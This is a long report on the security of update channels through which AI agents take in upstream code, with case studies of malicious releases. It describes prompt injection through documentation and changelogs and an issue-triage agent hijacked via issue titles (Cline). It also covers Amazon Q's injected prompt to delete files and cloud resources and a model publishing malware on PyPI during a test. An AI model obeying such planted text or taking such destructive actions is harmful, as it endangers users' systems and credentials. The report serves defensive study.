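# Security of update channels that let AI agents take in upstream code

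## What an update channel is, and what changes when an agent uses it

An update channel is the route by which new versions of a program reach the machines that run it, together with the rules for choosing and applying them. Phones, browsers and servers have relied on such channels for decades, and AI agents now do too. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often unattended. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs those tools, stores the agent's memory and enforces its permissions. Much of this code comes from upstream, meaning from outside projects and publishers that the operator (the person or company running the agent) doesn't control. Agents increasingly fetch and install it themselves. Whoever controls the channel can use the same mechanism to repair an agent or take it over.

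### From a commit to running code

When the maintainer of a small date-parsing library fixes a bug, they record the change in the project's source repository as a commit. A build service turns the source into a package, the file other people will download. The maintainer gives the package a version number and publishes it as a release on a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

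SLSA's *Build*, part of a framework for supply-chain security, describes a registry as a map from package names to fixed files. Publishing points a name at a new file. For security purposes, then, the registry is whoever can change which files installations accept under a name. If installations accept only packages signed with one particular key, the registry is whoever has access to that key.

A program that needs a library lists it as a dependency in a manifest, usually with a version range. *The package-lock.json guide* (Copes) gives the example of a project that lists the web framework Fastify at `^5.6.0`. The caret permits later releases within major version 5, so an install some weeks later may bring in 5.7.0 or 5.8.1 even though nobody has edited the project. Fastify also has dependencies with their own version ranges, so the number of packages grows quickly. *Setup Complete, Now You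 Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, a lockfile records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, the address it came from and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the package file's bytes. If even one byte changes, the hash no longer matches. Fixing an exact version or hash is called pinning, and it prevents newer versions from being installed without a decision to update.

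A cryptographic signature proves that the holder of a given key approved exactly these bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The npm registry signs each package's name, version and hash together. According to npm's *About registry signatures*, this protects against an attacker who runs a mirror or proxy and swaps the file on its way to the user.

The new code can then run at two points. The first is installation, because packages can carry scripts that the package manager executes. Until recently npm ran these scripts automatically. Version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, runs them only if the project has allowed them. The list of approved packages goes into the project's own manifest, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. This change matters because almost every worm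 and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time, according to Gooding (2026) in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. It does not affect the second point, when the program next loads the library and the new code runs with all the program's permissions.

### What an agent takes in

For an ordinary program, upstream material means the next version and its dependencies. For an agent, it also includes the harness, tools, skills, and model, along with the dependencies of whatever project the agent is working on.

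The harness is the most familiar case because it is a program with releases like any other. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, also accepts plugins, which run in the same process as its central service. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* page, operators should treat plugins as trusted code, and installing or updating one executes code. The boundary of the harness is getting harder to draw because coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and configuration (*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, 2026). Some changes to an agent therefore have no outside publisher.

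Tools are code the agent can call, for example to query a database. Many reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. An MCP server declares each tool's inputs and outputs, but not what access the tool needs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that a server offering file search could also run arbitrary shell commands.

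A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task, so part of a skill update is prose. Bhardwaj reports that, as of early 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace required no formal review or signing to publish a skill, and that an installed skill ran with the agent's full system privileges. If someone edits a skill's main instruction file while an agent is running, OpenClaw picks up the new version on the agent's next turn.

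Project dependencies work like the library in the example above, except that an agent now decides what to install. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) reports 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 code contributions by agents to popular GitHub repositories. About 45% of the changes added a package, and a quarter moved one to another version.

The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so it can change without a local install, and lockfiles don't cover changes made there. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) reports unplanned model changes during tests of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the model Claude Opus 5.5. In three of 360 runs, a safeguard flagged the task as sensitive, and Claude Code switched to the older Opus 4.8 for the rest of the run. Safety controls can also be on the server. Anthropic's *Permission modes*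 page describes an "auto mode", now the default for interactive terminal sessions, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic can turn this mode off remotely.

### Updating against waiting

Installing a release lets its publisher run code on the machine, but skipping it leaves in place every flaw the release fixes. Those flaws become easier to attack once the release is out, because anyone can compare the two versions and see what changed.

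Unfixed flaws and malicious releases are both real risks, and each of the obvious policies handles only one. A version range lets an agent receive fixes, but it also admits malicious upgrades. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes as particularly devious the case where a dependency with a trustworthy history turns malicious in a minor version upgrade. Pinning a version blocks that upgrade but keeps old flaws until somebody changes the pin. YUL, a tool built by Sharma and colleagues, checks each dependency an agent tries to declare against the registry and blocks any declaration that excludes the latest release. This is the right rule when the danger is a flaw that has already been fixed, but the wrong one when an attacker has just published the latest release, because the fewest people have examined the newest version.

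Whether it is safer to wait before installing a release depends on what the release changes. A week's delay is harmless for a new colour scheme but may do serious damage if the release fixes a vulnerability that attackers already exploit. A version number doesn't show which kind of release it is, and an attacker can describe malware as an urgent security fix.

Agents often use old versions without anyone having chosen to, because they recall version numbers from training data that ends at a past date. Without YUL, Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%, though a few of these were deliberate, for compatibility with older software. Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the dependencies agents added or updated had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, compared with 1.64% for people. They don't know whether the two groups were doing comparable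 work, so the gap deserves little weight. It is more telling that a patched version already existed for about 87% of the vulnerable versions the agents picked.

### What agents add

People have always installed packages carelessly. Bagmar and Saraf argue that a short pause before pressing enter happened to limit the harm, because a person might notice a strange web address or a misspelled name. An agent told to set up a project has no such pause. They tested nine combinations of harness and model by giving agents a series of rigged projects with a plain request to install everything. The agents corrected blatant misspellings such as `tranformers` in nearly every run, but almost all of them installed from untrusted registries. The harness mattered as much as the model. With the same model in a different harness, detection of one attack fell from ten out of ten runs to nine out of thirty.

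These experiments tested only agents, so they don't show how much a person's pause before running the code helped. It probably didn't help much, since by Bagmar and Saraf's rough count the misspelling `tdqm` (for the Python package `tqdm`) appears in more than 960 dependency lists on GitHub. Speed and scale are the stronger argument, because an agent goes from reading a name to running its code in seconds and can do so all day.

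Agents also act on text they read, such as setup guides, error messages and skill files. An attacker can plant instructions there for the model to follow, a technique known as prompt injection. Bagmar and Saraf cite work by Qu and colleagues in which explicit malicious instructions to coding agents never succeeded under strong defences, while the same payload hidden in documentation succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time. A release can therefore change an agent's behaviour without changing any code. A model can also mistake a genuine update notice for an attack. When YUL correctly notified DeepSeek of a newer release, the model's reasoning sometimes treated the message as a prompt injection, in one case because, according to that reasoning, version 7 of the package didn't exist. Version 7 did exist, but it was newer than the model's training data.

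A coding agent typically runs with its user's permissions and environment, which may include keys to source repositories, cloud accounts and registries. Malicious packages target these credentials, and GitHub says attackers steal them with install scripts so they don't have to wait for anyone to run the package. A stolen publishing credential is more useful to an attacker than the machine it came from, because it can be used to publish malicious releases of the victim's own packages. Some npm tokens skip two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) describes how, before GitHub restricted these tokens in mid-2026, an attacker with a leaked one could take over the account, create further tokens and add a maintainer.

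Finally, an agent may be able to change its own update settings. OpenClaw has a built-in tool, reserved for the owner's use, that can start an update of the agent's own installation. In early 2026 the tool could also write to the configuration, with a guard meant to protect sensitive settings. According to OSV's *OpenClaw*, an advisory in the OSV vulnerability database, the guard in versions before 2026.4.20 did not stop a model under an attacker's influence from changing which plugins were active and which MCP servers the agent used, and so which upstream code it loaded. A second advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), explains that the developers had kept a list of forbidden settings by hand and had not extended it as fast as the software gained new settings. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced it with a short list of permitted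 ones.

OpenClaw's current documentation describes a stricter limit, under which that tool cannot write configuration at all. Agents request lasting changes through a separate route, but under the "Full Access" permission setting, permitted changes go through without human approval.

### Where the harm comes from

Bad code can enter an update channel from five sources. The first four examples below come from SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, and none of them involved agents.

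| Source of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen publishing account | Someone with leaked or stolen credentials uploads a release | Codecov: an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that users downloaded directly |
| Hijacked build | The source is clean and the build adds something to it | SolarWinds: an implant on the build platform inserted malicious behaviour into each build |
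| Publisher who turns malicious | The person in control of a package publishes harmful code under its established name | event-stream: an attacker in control of an innocuous dependency released a malicious version |
| Compromised registry or mirror | The server delivers a different file from the one the publisher uploaded | A researcher ran mirrors of several popular registries and could have served malicious packages from them |
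| Honest but faulty release | Nobody attacks anything; the new version has a bug or a security hole | OpenClaw before 2026.4.23, with its outgrown list of forbidden settings |

The distinctions matter because a check that stops one source can be useless against another. Comparing hashes exposes a mirror that swaps files. It does nothing about a stolen account, since the thief's file is the very one that the registry hashes and signs. A faulty release passes every test of authenticity, because it is authentic. (Look-alike packages such as `tdqm` are a separate problem: there the channel works as designed and the installation has asked for the wrong thing.)

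Each of the five can also affect any dependency, direct or indirect. A publisher with a well-guarded account, a clean build and good intentions can still ship malicious code that came from a dependency.

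## How agents find, choose and apply new code

Whether a bad release reaches an agent depends partly on how the installation picks a version and who must approve it. Three agents handle this differently. Claude Code downloads finished programs from Anthropic. OpenClaw follows either labels that its maintainers move from one release to the next or the project's source code itself. NanoClaw, an open-source agent that people run from their own edited copy of the source, relies on a coding agent to merge upstream changes into that copy. The developers' documentation describes how the three updaters are meant to work, and it goes out of date quickly.

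### Claude Code

If installed with Anthropic's own installer, Claude Code checks for new versions at startup and periodically while it runs. According to Anthropic's setup page, it downloads and installs them in the background, and they take effect the next time the user starts the program. Nobody approves the individual updates. Anthropic signs a list of file hashes for each release. Anthropic's release notes run to November 10, 2026, and its settings reference is undated but covers Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Claude Code added on November 9.

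By default, the updater follows a channel called "latest", which carries every release as soon as it ships. Anthropic (2026) lists seven dated sets of changes between October 30 and November 10. Some of them change what the agent may do without asking, so a background update can loosen a restriction that the user had set. For example, since November 9, tool calls made by "mods", which are add-ons that Claude can write during a session, have not brought up a permission prompt even if the user's own rules require one, though rules that forbid an action outright still apply.

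The alternative channel, "stable", serves a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases with major regressions. Its users go without some features as a result. For example, a newly launched model may need a newer version of Claude Code than "stable" has, so anyone who wants that model immediately has to switch to "latest".

The installation method also affects which releases a user receives and when. The `claude-code` package on Homebrew, a package manager for macOS, follows the "stable" channel, as do the standard instructions for Linux package managers. Neither kind of installation updates automatically by default. Two people who have installed Claude Code may therefore be on different channels, with one receiving each release as it appears and the other receiving week-old releases only when they upgrade manually.

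Switching Claude Code from the "latest" channel to "stable" would normally install an older version, so Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the downgrade. If the user declines, it saves the current version number in a setting called `minimumVersion`, and the updater then installs nothing older. The user keeps the newer version until "stable" catches up.

Organisations can set a stricter limit with `requiredMinimumVersion` and `requiredMaximumVersion`, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in June with version 2.1.163. If the installed version is outside that range, Claude Code exits at startup with instructions to get an approved version. The updater also skips releases above the maximum. Setting both values to the same number should pin one exact version.

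Anthropic's settings reference describes some gaps in the version range. Claude Code checks the minimum version only at startup, so a session that is already open keeps running a version the organisation has just ruled out. It also ignores a value that isn't a valid version number, so a typo can remove the limit. The desktop app includes its own copy of Claude Code, and if an app update takes that copy above the maximum, local coding sessions in the app will not start.

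Only an administrator can set the required range, through managed settings, which Anthropic ranks above user and project settings. The channel and `minimumVersion` can also come from a project's settings file, which developers commit to the repository with the code. As documented, this file could therefore switch a contributor's updater to the "latest" channel, or set `minimumVersion` so high that the updater rejects every existing release. An organisation can prevent this by setting both values in managed settings.

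Two settings restrict Claude Code updates. `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` stops only the background check, so a person, or an agent with permission to run the command, can still use `claude update`. `DISABLE_UPDATES` blocks manual updates as well. Anthropic recommends it to organisations that distribute Claude Code themselves and need people to stay on the version provided.

Plugins, which can bundle skills and MCP servers, come through marketplaces that have their own update settings. Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official marketplaces and for those a user adds from claude.ai, and off for all others, including third-party ones. A session keeps the plugin versions it has loaded, so updates take effect in the next session. Plugins can therefore change even when an organisation fixes its version of Claude Code.

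### OpenClaw

OpenClaw distributes its packages through npm, where a publisher can attach movable labels called dist-tags to particular versions. OpenClaw's *Release channels* describes these tags as the source of truth for npm installations. An installation on the stable channel installs whichever version the `latest` tag points to, so anyone who can move that tag chooses the version.

The maintainers usually publish a build as a beta first. If it works well, they point `latest` at the same build without changing its version number, so stable users get exactly what the beta testers ran. But the maintainers can also publish straight to `latest`, and the tag doesn't show whether a build was a beta first.

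| Channel | Version it selects | What happens if automatic updates are on |
|---|---|---|
| stable | The one tagged `latest` | Announces an update after a delay |
| extended-stable | The one tagged `extended-stable`, an older release that still has support | Shows a notice but never installs anything |
| beta | The newer of those tagged `beta` and `latest` | Announces an update as soon as it finds a newer release |
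| dev | The current state of the main source branch | Checks every hour and announces an update if there are new commits |

The beta rule keeps testers from staying on an old beta after a newer stable release comes out. On extended-stable, the updater verifies the exact package it selected, and if verification fails, it stops without falling back to another channel. The dev channel is for development, and OpenClaw tells operators not to use it in production.

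For installations that run from a git copy with a saved stable or beta channel, the updater uses git tags instead of npm tags. OpenClaw tells its maintainers never to move or reuse a git tag, but the updater doesn't enforce this. It refreshes tags from the release repository and replaces the local copy of any that have changed, so the same version name can later refer to different code.

OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* explains when OpenClaw installs updates. The page is undated, but a companion page on the update process refers to version 2026.8.2 as an earlier release. Automatic updates are off by default and require OpenClaw to run as a managed service, which the operating system starts and restarts. If someone has started OpenClaw by hand in a terminal, it shows a notice and leaves them to install the update.

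On the stable channel, an installation waits for a fixed delay plus jitter, an extra wait that staggers updates across installations. The jitter is deterministic, so an installation doesn't draw a new random number at each check. The example configuration shipped with OpenClaw 2026.6.9, in June 2026, set a 6-hour delay and spread the jitter over 12 hours, so an installation would update between 6 and 18 hours after a release. Maintainers would have at least 6 hours to withdraw a seriously faulty release before any automatic stable update installed it. The delay has since been built in.

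When the update is due, OpenClaw starts what it calls a campaign:

1. It announces the update and waits for the agent's current work to finish.
2. It then starts a one-minute countdown. New work doesn't stop or reset the countdown.
3. If the work doesn't finish, a 15-minute deadline starts the update anyway.
4. An administrator can press "Hold 1 h", which postpones both the campaign and its deadline, but only once. They can also choose to update immediately.

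Open terminal sessions don't delay any of this, and the restart ends them for good.

On dev, the campaign also fixes the exact commit it announced. Otherwise, an administrator might review one set of changes and receive another, because developers may add commits to the main branch during the countdown. The announcement previews at most five commits from the fixed target, so after a busy day an administrator may see only part of the update. A manual dev update is not pinned and takes whatever is on the main branch at the time.

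In this design, administrators consent to updates by turning automatic updates on. After that, an update installs by default, though an administrator can delay it by an hour with the hold button or turn automatic updates off. Setting `update.checkOnStart` to false disables all automatic checks, even if automatic updates are on, and cancels any unfinished campaign. The environment variable `OPENCLAW_NO_AUTO_UPDATE` also disables automatic checks and installation.

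Manual updates from OpenClaw's browser dashboard are stricter, because they don't start until the person confirms them in a dialog that names the target and explains the effect of the restart. The dialog doesn't appear for campaigns, command-line updates or programs that request an update through OpenClaw's interface. When an agent runs `openclaw update`, a separate helper process takes over because the update has to stop the service the agent is running in.

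Another prompt appears if the selected version is older than the installed one. The `--yes` option skips it, and updates that go through the running service use that option. The prompt can therefore protect a person at a terminal, but not someone whose agent requests the update through the service.

According to a copy of OpenClaw's older documentation, beta releases installed immediately and the dev channel had no automatic updates. Beta users now get a warning first, and dev users can get unreviewed changes from the main branch without running a command.

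### NanoClaw

NanoClaw users are expected to change its source code, and adding a messaging channel copies more code into their installation. Replacing the whole program with each update would erase these changes, so NanoClaw uses git's merge function, which combines the changes that the user and the upstream project have made since their last common version. If both have edited the same lines, git reports a conflict and somebody has to decide what the result should be.

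NanoClaw's guide, last modified on October 20, 2026, tells users not to pull in the new code by hand. Each approved update records a version, a commit and a hash of the source files, and NanoClaw won't start if the running code doesn't match. The check works well for catching accidental changes, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who can write to the installation, because the record is stored there and the attacker could change it too.

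The approved way to update is a skill that the user runs by typing `/update-nanoclaw` in Claude Code. According to NanoClaw, the skill also works in the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The coding agent then follows written instructions and runs a script called the controller, which prepares, tests and installs the new version.

**Running the newest controller first.** The agent fetches the official repository, extracts the controller from the newest commit on the main branch into a temporary folder, and runs that copy instead of the one in the user's installation. According to Tessl's *update-nanoclaw*, a copy of the skill file in a registry of agent skills, this lets even an old installation use the newest safety code before anything changes.

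An updater with a bug normally has to install its own fix. OpenClaw has run into this problem with version 2026.8.2, whose updater won't run on Linux machines without a service manager. A later version contains the fix, but OpenClaw notes that the new version can't repair the old version's checks, so operators have to bypass them with a special option.

NanoClaw's solution runs new upstream code on the user's machine before anyone has tested or looked at it. The published steps fetch the code, unpack it and run it without checking a signature. NanoClaw has three channels. "Stable" follows the newest tagged release, "beta" also accepts release candidates and "edge" follows the main branch. But the controller comes from the main branch on all three, so a cautious user who has chosen "stable" still runs the latest committed version of that script. An attacker who could commit to the main branch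 could therefore reach that user without publishing a release.

Even on the stable update channel, a tagged release of NanoClaw doesn't determine all of the code that an update installs. Code for messaging channels such as Slack lives on a separate, long-running branch, and every update copies in the latest version from there.

The source of the controller also depends on local settings. If the user's git configuration already has an address named `upstream`, the skill uses it without checking that it belongs to NanoClaw. This suits people who follow someone else's modified version, but it gives whoever controls that address the same power as NanoClaw's maintainers.

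The controller creates a second working folder and merges the upstream changes there, so the running installation stays as it was. Merging is the default, but users can ask for a rebase, which replays their own changes on top of the new upstream code, or name individual commits to take.

If there is a conflict, the controller stops and the coding agent takes over. It is instructed to resolve the conflict in the second folder only, "preserving intentional local customizations", commit the result and resume. Suppose a user has rewritten a function that decides who may message the agent, and upstream has just fixed a security hole in the original function. The coding agent has to work out what the user wanted and whether the rewritten version has the same hole. It could keep the user's code and lose the fix, or apply the fix and undo a restriction the user added on purpose. Git can't detect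 either mistake, because it treats the merge as complete once the conflict markers are gone. NanoClaw's tests run next, but they would catch the mistake only if one of them covered it.

A different skill, `/migrate-nanoclaw`, updates heavily modified copies without merging. According to NanoClaw, the agent writes a guide to the user's customisations and then reproduces them on a clean copy of the new version. This skill also refreshes itself from upstream before doing anything else. Migrating this way avoids merge conflicts, but any customisation the agent leaves out of the guide is likely to be missing from the new installation.

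**Upstream text as instructions.** A coding agent doing this work reads commit messages, code and the changelog, all written by other people. The security company Snyk audited an earlier version of the skill on March 12, 2026. Snyk's *update-nanoclaw* (2026) rated the risk as medium because the skill used changelog lines marked `[BREAKING]` to decide which other skills to invoke. According to an older version of NanoClaw's guide, the agent listed those skills and ran the ones the user picked.

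Each new `[BREAKING]` changelog line now creates a requirement, and the service stays down until the agent has marked every requirement as completed. If the line names a skill, the agent's instructions are to read that skill and follow it directly. Tessl shows the current version as having passed a Snyk scan with no findings, but that is not much reassurance, because the agent still takes directions from upstream text and the skill now openly runs upstream code first.

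The agent shows the user the changes twice. After the merge, it shows the upstream commits, the groups of changed files, the requirements and any conflicts it has resolved. Then it lists the exact files, the required migrations and the rollback command, and asks for a single confirmation before it stops the service and switches to the new version. Claude Code and OpenClaw show the user far less than this.

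However, the confirmation comes only after the new controller has run and the trial has installed the new version's dependencies, built it and run its tests. All of that happens in a separate folder, but the code isn't sandboxed and runs with the user's permissions. Declining at this point protects the live installation and its data from a faulty release, but it doesn't undo anything that malicious code did during the preparation.

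The confirmation also depends on the agent asking for it. The skill instructs the agent to ask in ordinary conversation, so that it works with any coding agent. Before switching versions, the controller checks that the new version has passed its tests and that the live copy has no uncommitted changes and hasn't moved since preparation began. The documentation doesn't list the user's answer as a condition. An agent that misread a reply, or followed an instruction planted in a commit message, could run the command anyway, unless the coding agent's own permission prompt stopped it. OpenClaw's dashboard dialog doesn't have this weakness, because ordinary code waits for the user's click.

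### The three designs compared

NanoClaw requires the most user involvement but runs the most upstream material before asking the user. Claude Code runs nothing from the new version until the next start, when it runs all of it without having asked. In OpenClaw, how much upstream material runs during an update depends on the channel, because a dev update has to build the new source before testing it.

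| | Claude Code (November 2026) | OpenClaw (undated, after version 2026.8.2) | NanoClaw (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the updater fetches | A finished program | An npm package, or source code on dev | Source code to merge into the user's copy, plus the latest channel code |
| Who chooses the version | Anthropic, within any range the organisation sets | Maintainers, by moving a tag; on dev, whoever can commit to the main branch | Maintainers, by tagging a release; the coding agent decides how conflicts come out |
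| Who consents | Nobody for each update; users or administrators can turn updates off | The operator, once, by turning automatic updates on; an administrator can hold each update for an hour | The user, once per update, in a conversation with the coding agent |
| Upstream text or code in use before any check | None until the next start, when the whole new version runs | For packages, none before the trial run; on dev, dependency installation and the build | The newest controller from the main branch, then commit messages, code changes and the changelog |

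## Malicious releases that reached agents and their users

In five incidents between July 2025 and November 2026, harmful code or instructions got into packages and extensions that AI agents and their users install. Three involved malicious releases of Cline, Amazon Q and Microsoft's agent-framework under the products' real names, so anyone who asked for the newest version got the attacker's. In the other two, the attackers published their own packages. One of those attackers was an AI model that believed, or at least had been told, that it was in a simulation.

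### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use as an editor extension or as a command-line program installed from npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the main program was byte-for-byte the same as in version 2.2.3. The attacker had added only an install script, which downloaded the newest version of OpenClaw, another agent, and installed it for the whole machine, though users hadn't asked for it.

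The weakness dated from December 21, 2025, when Cline's maintainers set up an agent, running on Claude, to sort GitHub issues (bug reports and questions that people post). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The agent read the issue's title as part of its prompt and could run shell commands. Its workflow had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a build cache (stored files that later jobs reuse to save time) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Anyone who took over the agent could therefore tamper with files that the publishing workflow, which held the publishing tokens, would later use.

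Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* why tokens for test versions were enough to reach ordinary users. The two marketplaces that carry the editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so it works for all of that publisher's extensions. On npm, Cline put its nightly and production versions in the same package.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, tried three more times to reach someone, and published the details on February 9. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token didn't appear on the management page Cline used to check its work, so the page showed no active tokens. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered on February 11 that it had revoked everything,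 but the exposed token still worked six days later.

Cline has confirmed that the attacker published version 2.3.0 with the token Cline had failed to revoke. It is less certain how the attacker got the token. Khan showed in a copy of the repository that an issue title could make the agent run code, and found failed nightly runs from January 31 to February 3 that looked as if someone had tampered with the cache. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but the evidence doesn't identify the intruder or show that the same person released 2.3.0. In the timeline, Khan writes only that the publisher "presumably" exploited the same flaw. The Hacker News reports the theft through the agent as fact, though the same article says it isn't clear who was responsible. The attacker probably did get the token through the agent, since the flaw exposed that token and nobody has offered another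 explanation.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after publication (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). A user account had published it by hand, whereas earlier releases came from Cline's automated workflow and carried signed build records. Cline had adopted the safer automated method but, judging by the package metadata, had left the older token method switched on (Plate, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*).

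The early warning did little for most users, because an outside company can't take a release off npm. Version 2.3.0 remained the latest release until Cline published 2.4.0 at 11:23 a.m., almost eight hours after the attack began. Seven minutes later Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, which discourages people from installing a version but doesn't delete it. Plate found the file was still available for download.

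StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to plant on a machine because it can run commands and set up a background service that survives restarts. Plate points out that the attacker's script never started that service, and says the attack was more like a prank. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, also rates the severity as low. Plate's assessment fits the facts better, but users were lucky, because the attacker could have put anything in that install script.

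The damage could also have spread much further, because the same flaw exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extension. Khan cites a Cline announcement that puts the extension at 5 million installs. Cline replaced those tokens correctly on February 9. It has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and removed caches from its publishing workflows. When it revokes a credential, it now tests the credential itself instead of relying on a management page.

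### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. The `agent-framework` package on PyPI contains very little code and mainly installs the packages that implement the framework. On November 17, 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`.

Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), by the security company SafeDep, reports that the company's scanner flagged the release after 22 minutes. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The quarantine removed the file but not the attacker's permission to publish, and two minutes later the attacker released version 1.26.2, which hid the same malware under different file names. SafeDep flagged that version after 4 minutes,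 and PyPI quarantined it after about 8.

PyPI acted much faster here than anyone did in the Cline case. In a report on an earlier attack, PyPI (2026) says that security researchers scan new uploads and report malware through a priority channel. An outside company noticed the Cline problem even sooner, but the release stayed up until the maintainers responded.

Both versions contained credential-stealing malware that ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if no program there used the framework. The malware searched for keys and passwords in credential files and environment variables, including the variables of up to 300 other running processes. It also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* notes that both versions still depended on the genuine core package,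 so the framework worked as usual and users had no reason to suspect a problem.

A careful user could have found a few oddities. Microsoft normally uploads a ready-to-install package and a source archive for each release, but the attacker uploaded only the package. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, also found no matching release in Microsoft's source repository. The malicious Cline release could be identified by its missing signed build record, but this one could not, because SafeDep found that the genuine version 1.26.0 had no such record either. A rule against releases without one would have blocked Microsoft's genuine release as well as the attacker's.

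How the attacker obtained publishing rights is still unclear. SafeDep noticed that PyPI listed a second maintainer, `vibiret`, whose account was created on the day of the attack. That account is the obvious suspect, but PyPI doesn't publish who uploaded a file, and nobody has explained how the account got its access. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reported on November 22 that Microsoft had still not explained the breach. Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* reports that when Microsoft reopened its source repository on November 30, it said the malicious code had been in the published packages and not in the source.

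On November 18, the suspicious account could still publish to `agent-framework` and five related projects. Version 1.26.0 installs four of these alongside it and accepts any release of them below 2.0. This weakens the standard advice to go back to 1.26.0 and pin it, because someone who did so could have received new malware through one of the four. SafeDep found no new releases of them at that point.

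A complete lockfile avoids this problem because it also pins indirect dependencies. Installing from a lockfile made before the attack does not fetch 1.26.1. *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, is therefore too pessimistic in claiming that lockfiles would not have protected anyone, since the releases came from the real publisher. Lockfiles would not have protected people who created or refreshed them while a malicious version was the newest.

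The package gets about 192,500 downloads a month. TechRadar estimates around 150 downloads of the malicious versions, based on an average of 287 downloads an hour. At that rate, the first release alone would account for about 150 downloads, and the two together for nearly 190. Both figures are rough estimates because the rate is an average over all hours and all versions.

Read and colleagues at the security company Wiz found better evidence where the stolen data was sent. The malware sent it to a free service for inspecting web requests, which captured at most 50 requests. One machine could account for several, because the malware ran again when Python restarted. Some stolen data may never have arrived. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that the attacker's inbox was returning rate-limit errors when JFrog checked it.

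### Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker changed the source code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon then built and published the altered version itself, so the attacker didn't need stolen publishing rights.

Amazon's security bulletin AWS-2025-015 traces the incident to an overly permissive GitHub token in the build configuration of the assistant's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The attacker used this token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Amazon's marketplace account, which users trusted, published the release.

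Much of the payload was plain English. The news site 404 Media reported that the added code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An agent that can run commands can do such damage without conventional malware.

According to Amazon, a syntax error in the attacker's code kept it from running, and no customer's systems changed. None of Amazon's own checks had stopped the malicious release, which was available for days. After security researchers reported the problem, Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

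### PromptMink

The attackers in the PromptMink campaign built their own reputation, so they didn't need to break into anyone else's project. The security company ReversingLabs links the campaign to a North Korean group known as Famous Chollima, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets*.

The group published packages in two layers. The outer layer was useful-looking tools for cryptocurrency developers, and a reviewer who read only these would have found little wrong. The malware was in packages that the tools depended on. The attackers kept replacing those inner packages while the outer ones stayed up and kept their reputation, so removing a single harmful package does little against a campaign like this. ReversingLabs tracked more than 60 packages and over 300 versions in seven months.

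In February 2026, one of the harmful packages, `@validate-sdk/v2`, became a dependency of an autonomous trading agent. It was disguised as a validation tool but stole secrets and exposed cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic's Claude Opus reportedly co-authored the commit that added it.

ReversingLabs says that attackers increasingly shape malicious packages to appeal to AI coding assistants. This is plausible because an assistant choosing a package relies heavily on its description and documentation, and the attacker writes both. The trading-agent commit is weaker evidence for this claim than it may seem, because the co-author line shows that Claude took part in the commit, but the person working with it may have asked for that package by name.

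Later versions of the malware copied whole project folders and installed SSH keys, which can allow remote logins even after the victim deletes the package.

### A package published by Claude

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published malware on PyPI while taking a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions said it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

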